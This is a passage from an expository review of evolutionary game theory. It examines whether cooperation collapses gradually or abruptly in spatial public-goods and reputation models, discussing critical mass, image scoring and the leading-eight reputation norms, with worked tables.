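| 0.39 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.399 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

A researcher who varied w in steps of 0.1 would see cooperation fall from 40 per cent to zero. Even with steps of 0.05, it would appear to drop from 27 per cent to zero. Cooperators make up between 0 and 10 per cent of the population only in the last 0.01 of w before the threshold.

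Simulations are also least reliable near the threshold, where the detail is most needed. According to the exponents that Szabó and Fáth list, a population ten times closer to the threshold takes about 20 times as long to settle, and correlations between players extend about five times as far. They say that accurately measuring a share near 1 per cent could take several weeks on a personal computer of the time. On a small grid, the few remaining colonies may all die by chance before w reaches the true threshold. The measured curve then loses its lower end and looks more like a jump than it should.

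Approximate calculations can mislead in the same way. One common method calculates the probability of every pattern in a small block of players and ignores longer-range connections. Szabó and Fáth report that with blocks of four players, this method predicts that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma drops suddenly to zero. With blocks of nine, it predicts that cooperation declines continuously, in agreement with the simulations.

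### When extinction really is a jump

Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, wrote that nobody had yet found a discontinuous transition in a spatial game. Clear exceptions are now known, and they usually result from the rule players use to copy strategies.

One exception arises when players always copy their most successful neighbour. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) note in *Evolutionary game theory* that cooperators then die out discontinuously as the temptation T rises. The reason is easiest to see on a grid where each player has eight neighbours and does not play against itself. A cooperator on a straight edge earns 5, and the defector opposite earns 3T. When T is just below 5/3, every defector along the edge copies a cooperator, so the front advances one row per round. When T is just above 5/3, none does, and every straight front stops. Under the noisy imitation rule, such a small change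 in T would hardly alter the odds of copying.

Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, found similar jumps on random networks of 100,000 players with four neighbours each. Without noise, a player's choice depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. In this game, which one is larger changes only where 5/r is a whole number, and the share of cooperators jumped at r = 2.5 and r = 5 and stayed flat elsewhere. With noise (κ = 1), the share also varied for r between 2.5 and 5.

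Another form of randomness can also restore the continuous transition. In *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, Saif and Gade (2009) kept the rule of copying the most successful neighbour but made some cooperators defect at random in each round. As they raised the probability of random defection, cooperation died out as in directed percolation.

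In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), the same researchers, Saif and Gade, found a jump when they varied the timing of updates instead. Each player had a probability p of updating in each round, so that p = 1 means everyone updates together and a very small p means they update almost one by one. Players had eight neighbours, also played against themselves, and copied the most successful player nearby. Saif and Gade kept the temptation to defect at T = 1.83. At this value, cooperators can advance along straight edges, while defectors gain along ragged ones. Edges stay straight only if the players along them update together.

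Cooperators and defectors coexisted when p, which controlled the timing of updates, was high. Below about p = 0.868, everyone eventually defected, and the share of cooperators dropped abruptly to zero at the threshold instead of shrinking gradually. Just below the threshold, a mixed population could last a very long time before collapsing. Runs that artificially kept a few cooperators alive also showed hysteresis, although the gap between the two paths narrowed when the population had more time to settle. This is good evidence for a discontinuous transition, but the runs varied the timing of updates, not the reward for defecting.

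The reputation model of Zhang and colleagues has neither of these features. Its players copy with a fair amount of noise and update one at a time. In simpler games, the share of cooperators falls continuously to zero under these conditions. Reputation scores add only a short memory, because twenty rounds of defecting bring any score down to zero. Directed percolation is therefore a reasonable first guess for the transition at which increasing w eliminates the last cooperators.

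### Two transitions as the payoff weight rises

If the guess is right, there should be two continuous transitions as w rises. At the first, defectors begin to survive in a population of cooperators, and at the second, the last cooperators disappear. Cooperators and defectors should coexist between the two transitions. If the transitions are close enough together, they could look like a single jump.

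Dividing fitness by w shows how quickly conditions change. The result is payoff plus (1 − w)/w times reputation, with the noise also divided by w. A full reputation gap of 1 is then worth the following amounts of payoff:

| w | Value of a full reputation gap | Effective noise when κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Near w = 0.36, each increase of 0.01 in w lowers the value of a good reputation by about 0.08. If defectors can first persist at w = 0.36, and cooperators can survive a further loss of 0.4 in that value, cooperators would be gone by w = 0.42. A graph with points 0.05 apart would then show the two coexisting at only one or two points.

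A problem for this view is that mixtures of cooperators and defectors last much longer in the ordinary public goods game than in the reputation model. On a grid, Perc and colleagues report a mixture spanning 1.75 units of r, each worth at least as much to a cooperator as an extra reward of 1. If the same range applied to the reputation model, and full cooperation ended at w = 0.36, some cooperators would survive until w was about 0.97. Zhang and colleagues instead saw cooperation fall rapidly to zero, so something must make the mixture much narrower when reputation counts.

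More noise would make the collapse abrupt. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016) found that the mixture of cooperators and defectors disappears when the noise, κ, is near 10, and that the population then switches abruptly between full defection and full cooperation around r = 5. Takiguchi and Nemoto derived the same boundary for their random networks. With so much noise, only a slight bias towards better-paid neighbours remains, and it favours cooperators everywhere if r is above 5 and defectors everywhere if r is below 5. A low w increases the effective noise, but at w = 0.36 it is about 1.4, far short of 10.

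Reputation may narrow the range over which cooperation declines. When cooperators and defectors are mixed, they share long borders where players keep switching strategy. This switching narrows the reputation gap there and weakens the reward that held defectors back. The first defectors to establish themselves would then make it easier for others to spread. This feedback would only steepen the decline if weak, but could make it discontinuous if strong.

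## The view that cooperation needs a critical mass

On this view, cooperation collapses when the number of cooperators falls below a critical mass. If losing a few cooperators makes defecting more attractive, each loss makes the next one more likely, so cooperation can hold up for a long time as w rises and then collapse suddenly.

In a well-mixed population, the outcome depends on how cooperators' fitness advantage over defectors changes with the share of cooperators. If cooperators are less fit when rare but fitter when common, full defection and full cooperation are both stable. If they are fitter when rare but less fit when common, the population settles at a mixture, because whichever strategy becomes rare does better. The advantage equals the reputation gap times 1 − w, minus the free-riding gain times w, so it can vary with the share of cooperators through either the gap or the gain.

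### Three reputation gaps compared

An invented example shows how much cooperators' success depends on the gap. Let the free-riding gain be 2.5, as it is over five groups when r = 2.5. Cooperators then do better than defectors whenever the gap exceeds 2.5w/(1 − w). The table compares a constant gap of 0.75 with one that rises steadily from 0.5 (no cooperators) to 1 (all cooperators) and one that falls from 1 to 0.5.

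| w | Gap that cooperators need | Constant gap: outcome | Rising gap: critical mass | Falling gap: share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.44 | All cooperate | None needed | 100% |
| 0.18 | 0.55 | All cooperate | 10% | 90% |
| 0.22 | 0.71 | All cooperate | 41% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | All defect | 67% | 33% |
| 0.28 | 0.97 | All defect | 94% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 1.07 | All defect | No share is enough | 0% |

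With the rising gap, both outcomes are stable for w between 0.167 and 0.286. At w = 0.22, cooperators lead by 0.035 if half the population cooperates but trail by 0.043 if 30 per cent do. With the falling gap, a mixture is stable over the same range, and the share of cooperators declines smoothly from 1 to 0. With a constant gap, the outcome switches once, at w = 0.231, and there is no stable mixture or range where both outcomes are stable.

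The rising gap also produces hysteresis. Cooperation survives until w reaches 0.286, but once it has collapsed, it returns only when w falls below 0.167, even if a few cooperators always remain. Between these values, a shock can make cooperation collapse without any change in w. At w = 0.25, cooperation would die out if more than a third of the players defected at once.

Simulations that all begin with the same share of cooperators cannot distinguish a rising gap from a constant one. Zhang and colleagues began with about half the players cooperating. In the rising-gap example, such a population would collapse at w = 0.231, where the critical mass reaches 50 per cent. The constant gap gives the same threshold, so a graph of final cooperation against w would look identical in both cases. Runs that began with 20 or 80 per cent cooperators would tell them apart.

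### Whether the gap rises or falls with cooperation

*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) models how the gap in reputation between contributors and others depends on how many people contribute. In the model, people differ in how much they care about others, and their behaviour reveals it. When hardly anyone contributes, those who do must be unusually generous, so they gain honour. Refusing brings stigma when nearly everyone else contributes, because it reveals unusual selfishness. When both choices are common, neither reveals much, so social pressure is weakest at intermediate levels of participation if most people care about others to a middling degree.

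Such a gap shrinks when participation falls from nearly universal to moderate, as the critical-mass account requires, but grows again when contributors become rare. A community whose members copied one another in response to such a gap could tip suddenly from near-universal cooperation to a minority who still contribute for the honour. But the people in Bénabou and Tirole's model consider how an action will look, whereas players in the reputation games simply copy others.

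The running score that Zhang and colleagues use would probably have the opposite effect in a well-mixed population. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators have scores close to the limit of 20. If the two strategies are about equally fit, a defector switches back after only about two rounds, so the gap between cooperators' and defectors' scores is about 2 points, or 0.1 on the fitness scale. When nearly everyone defects, the few cooperators also switch back too soon to build up much of a score, and the gap is again about 0.1. When half the population cooperates, players switch less often, and the gap grows to about 3.5 points, or 0.17, after accounting for the limits on scores.

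By this rough calculation, the gap is widest when half the players cooperate. With a free-riding gain of 2.5, everyone would cooperate until w reached about 0.04. Cooperation would then decline gradually until about half the players still cooperated, and near w = 0.065 it would drop abruptly to zero. The gap may vary differently on a grid because players inside patches switch much less often.

### Games that mix pairs and triples

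The gain from free-riding can also change with the share of cooperators. In *Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2024), players have no reputations and play both two-player and three-player games. In a three-player game, whether a player gains by cooperating depends on what both of the others do.

In a pair, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns 1.1, and the cooperator loses 0.1. Defecting therefore earns 0.1 more whatever the other player does. The same holds in a triple if the other two players both cooperate or both defect. But if one cooperates and the other defects, cooperating earns 0.5 more in the researchers' main example, so a player gains by being the second cooperator in a triple but not by being the first or third.

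Let q be the share of a player's games that are triples, and x the share of cooperators. With these payoffs, the researchers' equation for a well-mixed population reduces to

cooperator's lead in payoff = 1.2q × x(1 − x) − 0.1

The term x(1 − x) appears because cooperating pays only when one co-player cooperates and the other defects. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the population cooperates. If q is below 1/3, the lead is negative for every x and everyone ends up defecting. Above 1/3, it is positive over a range of x, with the following results:

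| Share of games that are triples | Critical mass | Stable share of cooperators above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No share is enough | None |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 79% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% |

Some defectors always survive, because a lone defector among cooperators still earns 0.1 more than they do.

Civilini and colleagues simulated this game on random networks, using 1,500 players in their main runs and an average of 20 games per player. From runs with different population sizes, they estimated that in an infinitely large population the cooperative state would appear at q = 0.334 ± 0.005. They call the transition explosive because when cooperation appears, at least half the population cooperates. If the members of a cooperating population gradually replaced triples with pairs, cooperation would decline to about half the population and then suddenly disappear.

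The result depends on who plays with whom. On regular lattices, cooperators could still survive, but the researchers found no bistability. This matters for the reputation models because their sudden collapse appears on a grid.

### The sign that separates a decline from a jump

Villegas and Meloni used the same game to find when cooperation fades gradually and when it changes abruptly. They varied the sucker's payoff S, which is what a lone cooperator earns among defectors. Lowering S puts rare cooperators at a greater disadvantage, much as raising w does in the reputation model.

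When cooperators are rare, the change in their share x is approximately

rate of change of x = a₁x + a₂x² − a₃x³ + movement between neighbouring areas + chance

The first coefficient, a₁, equals S/2, so it measures how an isolated cooperator fares. The second, a₂, reflects how the cooperators' advantage changes as they start to meet one another. The chance term is proportional to the square root of x, so it is zero when no cooperators remain.

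The sign of a₂ decides what kind of transition occurs:

- If a₂ is negative, cooperators do worse as they become more common. They survive only when a₁ is positive, and their share shrinks to zero as a₁ does. The transition is continuous.
- If a₂ is positive, cooperators help one another. The a₂x² term can then outweigh a negative a₁, provided x is large enough. When a₁ is only slightly negative, the critical mass is roughly −a₁/a₂. As S falls, the cooperative state eventually disappears while many players are still cooperating, and the transition is discontinuous.

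With a temptation payoff of 1.1, a₂ equals (1.1q − 0.1)/2 at S = 0. It changes sign at q = 1/11, so about 9 per cent of games must be triples before a jump becomes possible. Physicists call the point at S = 0 and q = 1/11 a tricritical point, where a line of continuous transitions becomes a line of discontinuous ones.

The full equation for a well-mixed population gives the following outcomes:

| Sucker's payoff S | Pairs only: share of cooperators | Half triples: stable share of cooperators | Half triples: critical mass |
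|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 83% | None needed |
| 0.01 | 9% | 82% | None needed |
| −0.05 | 0% | 81% | 11% |
| −0.1 | 0% | 79% | 21% |
| −0.2 | 0% | 74% | 42% |
| −0.3 | 0% | 0% | No share is enough |

When all interactions are in pairs, cooperation gradually disappears as S falls towards zero. When half are in triples, cooperation hardly declines until S reaches about −0.26, where it drops from 62 per cent to nothing. But the critical mass grows as S falls, so the population becomes more vulnerable long before its level of cooperation changes much.

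For S = −0.1, the equation predicts that cooperation begins at q = 1/3, matching the simulations of Civilini and colleagues. Villegas and Meloni also examined populations of 10 to 500,000 players at S = 0, where cooperators neither gain nor lose when they are very rare. In the continuous case, making the population 100 times larger reduced the typical share of surviving cooperators tenfold. At the tricritical point, the same increase reduced the share only about 4.6-fold, as theory predicts.

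The same sign rule applies to the invented reputation gaps. The rising gap corresponds to a positive a₂ and gives a jump with a critical mass, while the falling gap corresponds to a negative a₂ and gives a smooth decline.

### A memory can replace the group

Villegas and Meloni then asked whether the jump needs groups of three at all. They built a model in which every event involves at most two things, either two players or a player and a trace of an earlier meeting. The traces soon fade:

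- Two cooperators who meet leave an encouraging trace, which can turn a defector into a cooperator.
- A cooperator and a defector who meet leave a discouraging trace, which can turn a cooperator into a defector.
- A defector who comes across an encouraging trace can leave a discouraging trace of its own.

Encouraging traces settle at a density of x², which is also the chance that two randomly chosen players both cooperate. Finding such a trace therefore affects a defector much as meeting two cooperators at once would. Villegas and Meloni reproduced the coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ of the original game by adjusting the rates at which traces change players' behaviour.

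In simulations with 20,000 players and S = −0.1, the two models had the same transition. Cooperation appeared at q = 1/3, where half the players cooperated, and rose to about 70 per cent at q = 0.4. The critical mass also matched. The chance of reaching the cooperative state jumped from 0 to 1 around the predicted starting share, and the jump became sharper in larger populations. In a broader review in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) likewise concludes that bistability and sudden transitions do not by themselves show that a system has group interactions.

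Reputation is also a memory of past acts, so models that combine it with games between pairs could in principle have a critical mass, but they need not. The traces directly change what players do, and a trace left by two cooperators can influence anyone. A reputation score stays with one player and affects only how attractive that player is to copy. Reputation produces the same feedback only if it gives cooperators a bigger advantage as they become more common.

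Reputations also last much longer than traces. In the main simulations, a trace lasted on average about a tenth of the time in which each player has one chance to imitate. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a full reputation score takes twenty rounds to wear off. Villegas and Meloni warn that discouraging traces that fade very slowly can make the cooperative state unstable. Memories that never fade can change the type of transition.

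The evidence for a jump comes from well-mixed populations and random networks. In two dimensions, Villegas and Meloni tested only the continuous case. Their simulations on a triangular grid showed directed percolation. In one version, every game had three players, but the payoffs made it unprofitable to be the second cooperator, so a₂ was negative. On the grid, cooperators in that version also needed S to be above 0.262 to survive, instead of above 0. These tests therefore don't show whether a positive a₂ would produce a jump on a grid.

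### Other sources of a critical mass

Bistability can also arise when defection degrades the game itself. In Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, a cooperator pays 0.1 to provide a benefit of 1.1. A group with fewer than two cooperators slips into a poorer game, in which a player who meets a cooperator receives a smaller benefit. Call the reduction e. In a pair, two cooperators keep the full benefit, but a defector who exploits a cooperator loses e. If all games are between pairs, the cooperator's lead is

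ex − 0.1

The critical mass is therefore 0.1/e, which is 50 per cent for e = 0.2 and 25 per cent for e = 0.4. If e is below 0.1, no share of cooperators is large enough. This mechanism needs only a penalty for exploitation that doesn't apply to mutual cooperation, and it works without triples or a memory of earlier rounds.

Chen and colleagues checked their theory with simulations of 5,000 players, which started with random shares of cooperators and let players occasionally change strategy at random. The theory and simulations generally agreed for smaller values of e. At e = 0.8, the theory predicted two stable outcomes, but only cooperation was stable in simulations with many triples. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to clusters and to the randomness of copying, which can move a population out of full defection. A critical mass this small (about 5 per cent if every game is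 a triple) may not be a real obstacle to cooperation.

In the reputation model of Yue and colleagues, two players with above-average reputations play a more valuable game together. If such players are mostly cooperators, the extra value goes mainly to pairs of cooperators, much as in Chen and colleagues' model. A critical mass is therefore more plausible in Yue and colleagues' model than in Zhang and colleagues' model without fines, where reputation affects only whom players copy.

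Groups can also need a critical mass when each contribution adds more to the pool than the one before. Llabrés and colleagues give the range of r in which both outcomes are stable, which is 2.41 to 5 for groups of five in which each contribution adds 20 per cent more than the last. At r = 3, the critical mass is 68 per cent.

Cooperation can need a critical mass even when the reputation gap is constant. With r = 2.5 in this payoff formula and each contribution adding 10 per cent more than the last, the gain from free-riding over five groups falls from 2.5 when nobody cooperates to 1.34 when everybody does. With a constant reputation gap of 1, full cooperation and full defection are then both stable for w between 0.286 and 0.427. Contributions in Zhang and colleagues' model all add the same amount, so this cannot explain the collapse there, but many real projects yield little until enough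 people join.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, studied groups that sometimes have increasing returns and sometimes diminishing ones. When the odds of each were fixed and r was below the group size, the population either always ended in full defection or had two stable outcomes, full defection and full cooperation. In groups of five, if 80 per cent of games had increasing returns and each contribution changed the value of the next by 40 per cent, r had to exceed only 1.61 for cooperation to become stable. When diminishing returns became more likely as cooperation spread, cooperation could rise and fall endlessly. Llabrés and colleagues found that when pairs had diminishing returns and triples had increasing ones, full cooperation and a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors could both be stable, so falling below the critical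 mass did not always eliminate cooperation.

The position of the first cooperators in a network can matter as much as their number. Llabrés and colleagues also simulated networks in which a few players, known as hubs, have far more connections than the rest. When 5 per cent of players cooperated at the start, cooperation spread much more easily from the hubs than from poorly connected players. Expressing a critical mass as a share of the population can therefore mislead when some people are much more influential than others.

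Reputation can speed up a collapse in groups too. In *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (2025), a larger share of three-player games helped cooperation under favourable conditions, but in the prisoner's dilemma it spread bad reputations faster and hastened the breakdown. There is also some evidence of a critical mass among people. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports experiments in 134 Honduran villages and puts the threshold at about 60 per cent of a group being high contributors early on.

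### Why a critical mass may be harder to see on a grid

When people interact mainly with neighbours, some areas can have a critical mass while others lack one. In *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, Rao and Huang (2026) tested how this affects the jump in cooperation. Their players played in pairs and triples, with either increasing or diminishing returns in the triples. In one version of the network, the triples joined players at random. In the other, the members of every triple were also connected in pairs, forming closed triangles.

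With increasing returns and random triples, most of 3,000 runs near the threshold ended close to full cooperation or full defection. Rao and Huang then raised and lowered the multiplier r in small steps and found clear hysteresis, which did not shrink when they increased the population from 500 to 800 players. With closed triangles, the runs ended at many levels of cooperation and the hysteresis was much weaker. Small clusters of cooperators survived more easily on these networks but spread less easily to the whole population. With diminishing returns, they found no visible hysteresis.

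Averages can therefore hide a critical mass. If half the runs at some value of w end in full cooperation and half in full defection, average cooperation is 50 per cent, even though no run ended there. Zhang and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each setting, so intermediate values on their graph don't necessarily mean that the two strategies coexisted.

On a large grid, the position of the jump also depends less on the starting share of cooperators. Villegas and Meloni point out that when cooperation and defection are both stable, the jump occurs where the boundary between a cooperating area and a defecting one stops moving. If the boundary moves into the defecting area, a single large patch of cooperators can take over the grid, even if cooperators start well below the critical mass for a well-mixed population.

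For the invented rising gap, a simple approximation that treats the spread of cooperation as diffusion puts this point at w = 0.231, where the critical mass is 50 per cent. A large enough patch of defectors would spread above that value, and a large enough patch of cooperators would spread below it. Hysteresis, which occurs from w = 0.167 to 0.286 in a well-mixed population, could then shrink to a narrow band on a grid if large patches of both kinds were present or had time to form.

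## The view that reputation matters only through how others treat you

In the fourth account, fitness depends only on payoff. A good name matters because other people help those who have one, so cooperation collapses when that help no longer makes up for what players give up by cooperating. When fitness is instead a weighted mix of payoff and reputation, a good name makes a player more likely to be copied, however others treat that player.

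### Whether weighted fitness assumes its own result

Critics can object that weighted fitness assumes the reward that a theory of cooperation should explain. In Zhang and colleagues' model, reputation is a running record of a player's contributions, so adding it to fitness directly rewards contributing. At w = 0.3, a full reputation gap is worth 2.33 units of payoff. Free-riding across five groups gains a player 2 units when r = 3, so the reputation reward gives a contributor higher fitness than a defector with the same co-players. The game is then no longer a dilemma, so it isn't surprising that everyone cooperates.

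Also, no player has to give up payoff to provide a reputable neighbour's bonus. Outside the model, rewarding people usually means helping them, which requires giving something up, and why anyone would do that is a large part of the puzzle.

In theories of indirect reciprocity, Ann helps Bob, Carol hears about it, and Carol later helps Ann. Carol gives up some of her own payoff to help Ann, so the theory has to explain why she does better by helping than by refusing. These theories treat fitness as payoff alone, which corresponds to w = 1 in the weighted formula. In Zhang and colleagues' runs without fines, cooperation collapses at values of w well below 1.

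Defenders of weighted fitness can reply that people copy those they respect, not only those who earn the most. In *The Big Man Mechanism*, prestigious leaders influence their followers this way. On this view, the reputation bonus describes how people learn, so nobody has to provide it.

This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't explain why people admire generosity or why they keep copying it even when this lowers their own payoff. In a well-mixed population where nobody treats reputable players better, people who copied the rich would probably free-ride more and earn more than people who copied the respected. If habits of copying also spread according to payoff, w would tend to rise until cooperation failed.

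### Image scoring

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents the best-known model of indirect reciprocity. Players meet in random pairs, and one of the two can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. Helping raises the helper's score by 1, and refusing lowers it by 1. Each player has a standard, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to 5, so a player with k = −5 helps everyone and a player with k = 6 helps no one.

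In one simulation, 100 players started each generation with a score of zero and had about 2.5 interactions each. Helping raised the recipient's payoff by b = 1 and lowered the helper's by c = 0.1, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player had k = 0, meaning that they helped anyone with a score of zero or higher, including newcomers. The same two players almost never met twice, so returned favours cannot explain the result.

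Reputation scores sustained cooperation only because players acted on one another's scores. When players considered only their own score, they cooperated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of interactions. When they also considered the recipient's, they cooperated in 55 to 80 per cent, depending on the rules and how much they could observe. If everyone saw every act, players using the most common of the more calculating strategies stopped helping once their own score reached 1, because a higher score brought no further benefit. If only some players saw each act, those using the most common such strategy kept helping until their score reached 4.

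### How much people need to know about each other

Suppose a player knows a partner's reputation with probability q. (In the games with pairs and triples, q was instead the share of games that are triples.) A discriminator helps everyone except those it knows to be defectors. In each round, every player has one chance to give help and one to receive it.

In a population made up entirely of discriminators, a player who stops helping saves c in each round. The next potential helper knows about it with probability q and refuses, so the defector loses b with that probability. Defecting therefore fails to pay only if

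q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, players need to know more than a third of their partners' reputations. Nowak and Sigmund compare this condition with Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives can evolve when relatedness exceeds c/b. In their condition, the share of partners whose reputations a player knows replaces relatedness.

The condition shows when discriminators can keep defectors out, but not how they become common. Let x be the share of discriminators, with defectors making up the rest, and assume that refusing a known defector does no harm to one's name. The average payoffs per round are:

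- for a discriminator, bx − c[x + (1 − x)(1 − q)]
- for a defector, bx(1 − q)

Discriminators always help each other, and they help defectors only when they don't recognise them. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives

discriminator's lead = qx(b − c) − c(1 − q)

This is positive when x is above

c(1 − q) / [q(b − c)]

With b = 3 and c = 1, the critical mass is 50 per cent at q = 0.5 and 12.5 per cent at q = 0.8. It reaches 100 per cent when q = c/b, so the two conditions agree.

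### What it means for payoff to outweigh reputation

In this account, payoff outweighs reputation when the cost of helping rises relative to its benefit (c/b), or people's knowledge of each other (q) falls, until q is no longer greater than c/b. The account has no payoff weight that could be raised.

If b = 3 and q = 0.5, for example, a population of discriminators cooperates fully until c reaches 1.5, and then defectors take over. As c rises, the critical mass of discriminators grows from 20 per cent at c = 0.5 to 50 per cent at c = 1 and 88 per cent at c = 1.4. Just below c = 1.5, everyone still cooperates, but a small group of defectors is enough to make cooperation collapse.

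Restoring cooperation is harder. A few discriminators among many defectors lose about c(1 − q) per round by helping strangers who turn out to be defectors. Universal defection is therefore stable at every q below 1, and reducing c or raising q does not by itself reverse the collapse. Raising q does make a recovery by chance easier, because fewer discriminators are needed to start it. At q = 0.99, the critical mass is only about 0.5 per cent, or 18 discriminators among 3,600 players.

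The probability q that a player knows another's reputation can fall as a group grows. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations in which about 10 randomly chosen players saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50, and 18 per cent in groups of 100. These are averages over many generations in which cooperation rose and fell, so the 47 per cent figure does not mean that about half the players were cooperative at any given time.

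On this view, discriminators do just as well if b and c both double, because c/b is unchanged. Under weighted fitness with a capped reputation score, higher stakes make cooperation collapse at a lower w. An experiment that raised costs and benefits together could therefore help distinguish the two accounts. Cooperation would still suffer on this view if costs rose proportionally faster than benefits, as they do in Stewart and Plotkin's main example. There, a community with q = 0.5 would stop cooperating once b/c fell below 2.

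Reputation could also work in both ways at once, with people helping those of good repute and copying them as well. If g is the reputation gap, the discriminator's lead in fitness becomes

w[qx(b − c) − c(1 − q)] + (1 − w)g

The table shows what happens to a population of discriminators as w rises, with b = 3, c = 1 and a constant gap of 1.

| Chance of knowing a partner's reputation, q | Discriminator's lead in payoff | Cooperation collapses at |
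|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | w = 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | w = 0.71 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | w = 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | No value of w |

Once q exceeds c/b, no increase in w can destroy established cooperation, but respect still matters for getting it started. At q = 0.5, discriminators can spread from very small numbers when w is below 0.67. They need a critical mass of 25 per cent at w = 0.8 and 50 per cent at w = 1.

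In Zhang and colleagues' model without fines, reputation affects only copying (q = 0), so this view cannot explain the collapse there. It applies better to Yue and colleagues' model, where reputation also affects which game people play.

Even when only payoff counts, the collapse need not be sudden. In Shen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, some players pay a small fee to inspect a partner and walk away from defectors, collecting a small fixed payoff for leaving. The others cooperate or defect without looking. In a well-mixed population, all these types can coexist if leaving pays more than inspection costs. From the researchers' equations, the share of players willing to cooperate is then

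1 − (cost of inspection)/(payoff for leaving)

If the payoff from leaving is 0.5, this share is 80 per cent when inspection costs 0.1 and 20 per cent when it costs 0.4. The share falls continuously to zero as the cost approaches 0.5.

### Why a justified refusal is a problem

The critical mass of 50 per cent at q = 0.5 rests on the assumption that refusing a defector is harmless. Under image scoring, however, every refusal lowers a player's score, so a discriminator who turns away a defector looks like a defector to the next person who checks. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, describe this as a costly form of punishment and ask why anyone would evolve to carry it out.

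Nowak and Sigmund's payoff formula gives the size of the problem in a simplified version, where a player's name depends only on the last chance to help. When the game lasts many rounds, the critical mass becomes c/(bq). With b = 3 and c = 1, the two assumptions compare as follows:

| q | Critical mass if refusing a defector is harmless | Critical mass under image scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No share is enough | No share is enough |
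| 0.4 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 35% |

The condition q > c/b is the same in both columns because discriminators who meet only one another never have to refuse help. But under image scoring, rare discriminators face a large barrier even when information is very good. Games must also last long enough for a bad reputation to hurt, which requires the average number of rounds to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). This threshold is 5 at q = 0.5 and about 2.4 at q = 0.8.

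Players who help everyone can also undermine cooperation. In a population without defectors, they do as well as discriminators, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are too few discriminators, defectors can invade. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with mutation, this cycle repeated endlessly, and cooperation lasted much longer without unconditional helpers.

Cooperation is even less stable when players sometimes fail to give the help they intended. Brandt and Sigmund calculated that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers is then in balance when both earn the same, but that defectors also earn the same at that point. A small chance drop in the number of discriminators then lets defectors take over. Brandt and Sigmund also found that defectors can't invade the mixture if players learn more about others' reputations as they get older, provided that players are well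 enough informed on average and usually live for more than one round. Even then, universal defection remains stable.

### Standing and the leading eight

A more direct repair is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Under a rule called standing, a player in good repute loses it only by refusing someone who is also in good repute. A player in bad repute recovers by helping anyone. Stern judging is stricter and also condemns helping people of bad repute. The three rules judge a player of good repute as follows:

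| What the player does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested all 4,096 combinations of 16 rules for deciding whom to help and 256 rules for judging an act. Only eight combinations, now called the leading eight, sustained high levels of cooperation and resisted invasion in the donation game. Under all eight, an unjustified refusal to help harms a person's reputation, while a justified one does not. The eight differ mainly in the reputation they assign to people who help someone of bad repute.

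Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations. Their observers could also consider what the other player did. They tested each combination in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, with a 2 per cent chance of error in both acting and judging.

A group of 1,024 combinations stood out as cooperative and very stable. In each, players with good reputations help the good and refuse the bad, and observers approve of exactly those who follow this strategy, at least when the partner follows it too. Peña and colleagues call such rules consistent. A consistent rule separates players who follow the strategy from those who don't, so help goes mostly to those who follow it. Of the leading eight, only stern judging (L6) and a rule labelled L2 are consistent.

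When errors are very rare, only 256 of the combinations are stable in all three kinds of game, and L2 is the only one of the leading eight among them. Players who follow L2 cooperate whenever their own reputation is bad, even if their partner's is bad too, and this immediately restores their good reputation. Under stern judging, two players with bad reputations defect against each other, which in some snowdrift games lowers their payoffs enough for L2's more contrite strategy to invade. Four of the other seven approve of helping players with bad reputations, and unconditional cooperators can invade them in stag hunts.

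### When people disagree about who is good

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Peña and colleagues make the same assumption. In their model, a single observer judges each interaction and the whole community accepts the verdict. If people can disagree about reputations, one mistake can spread.

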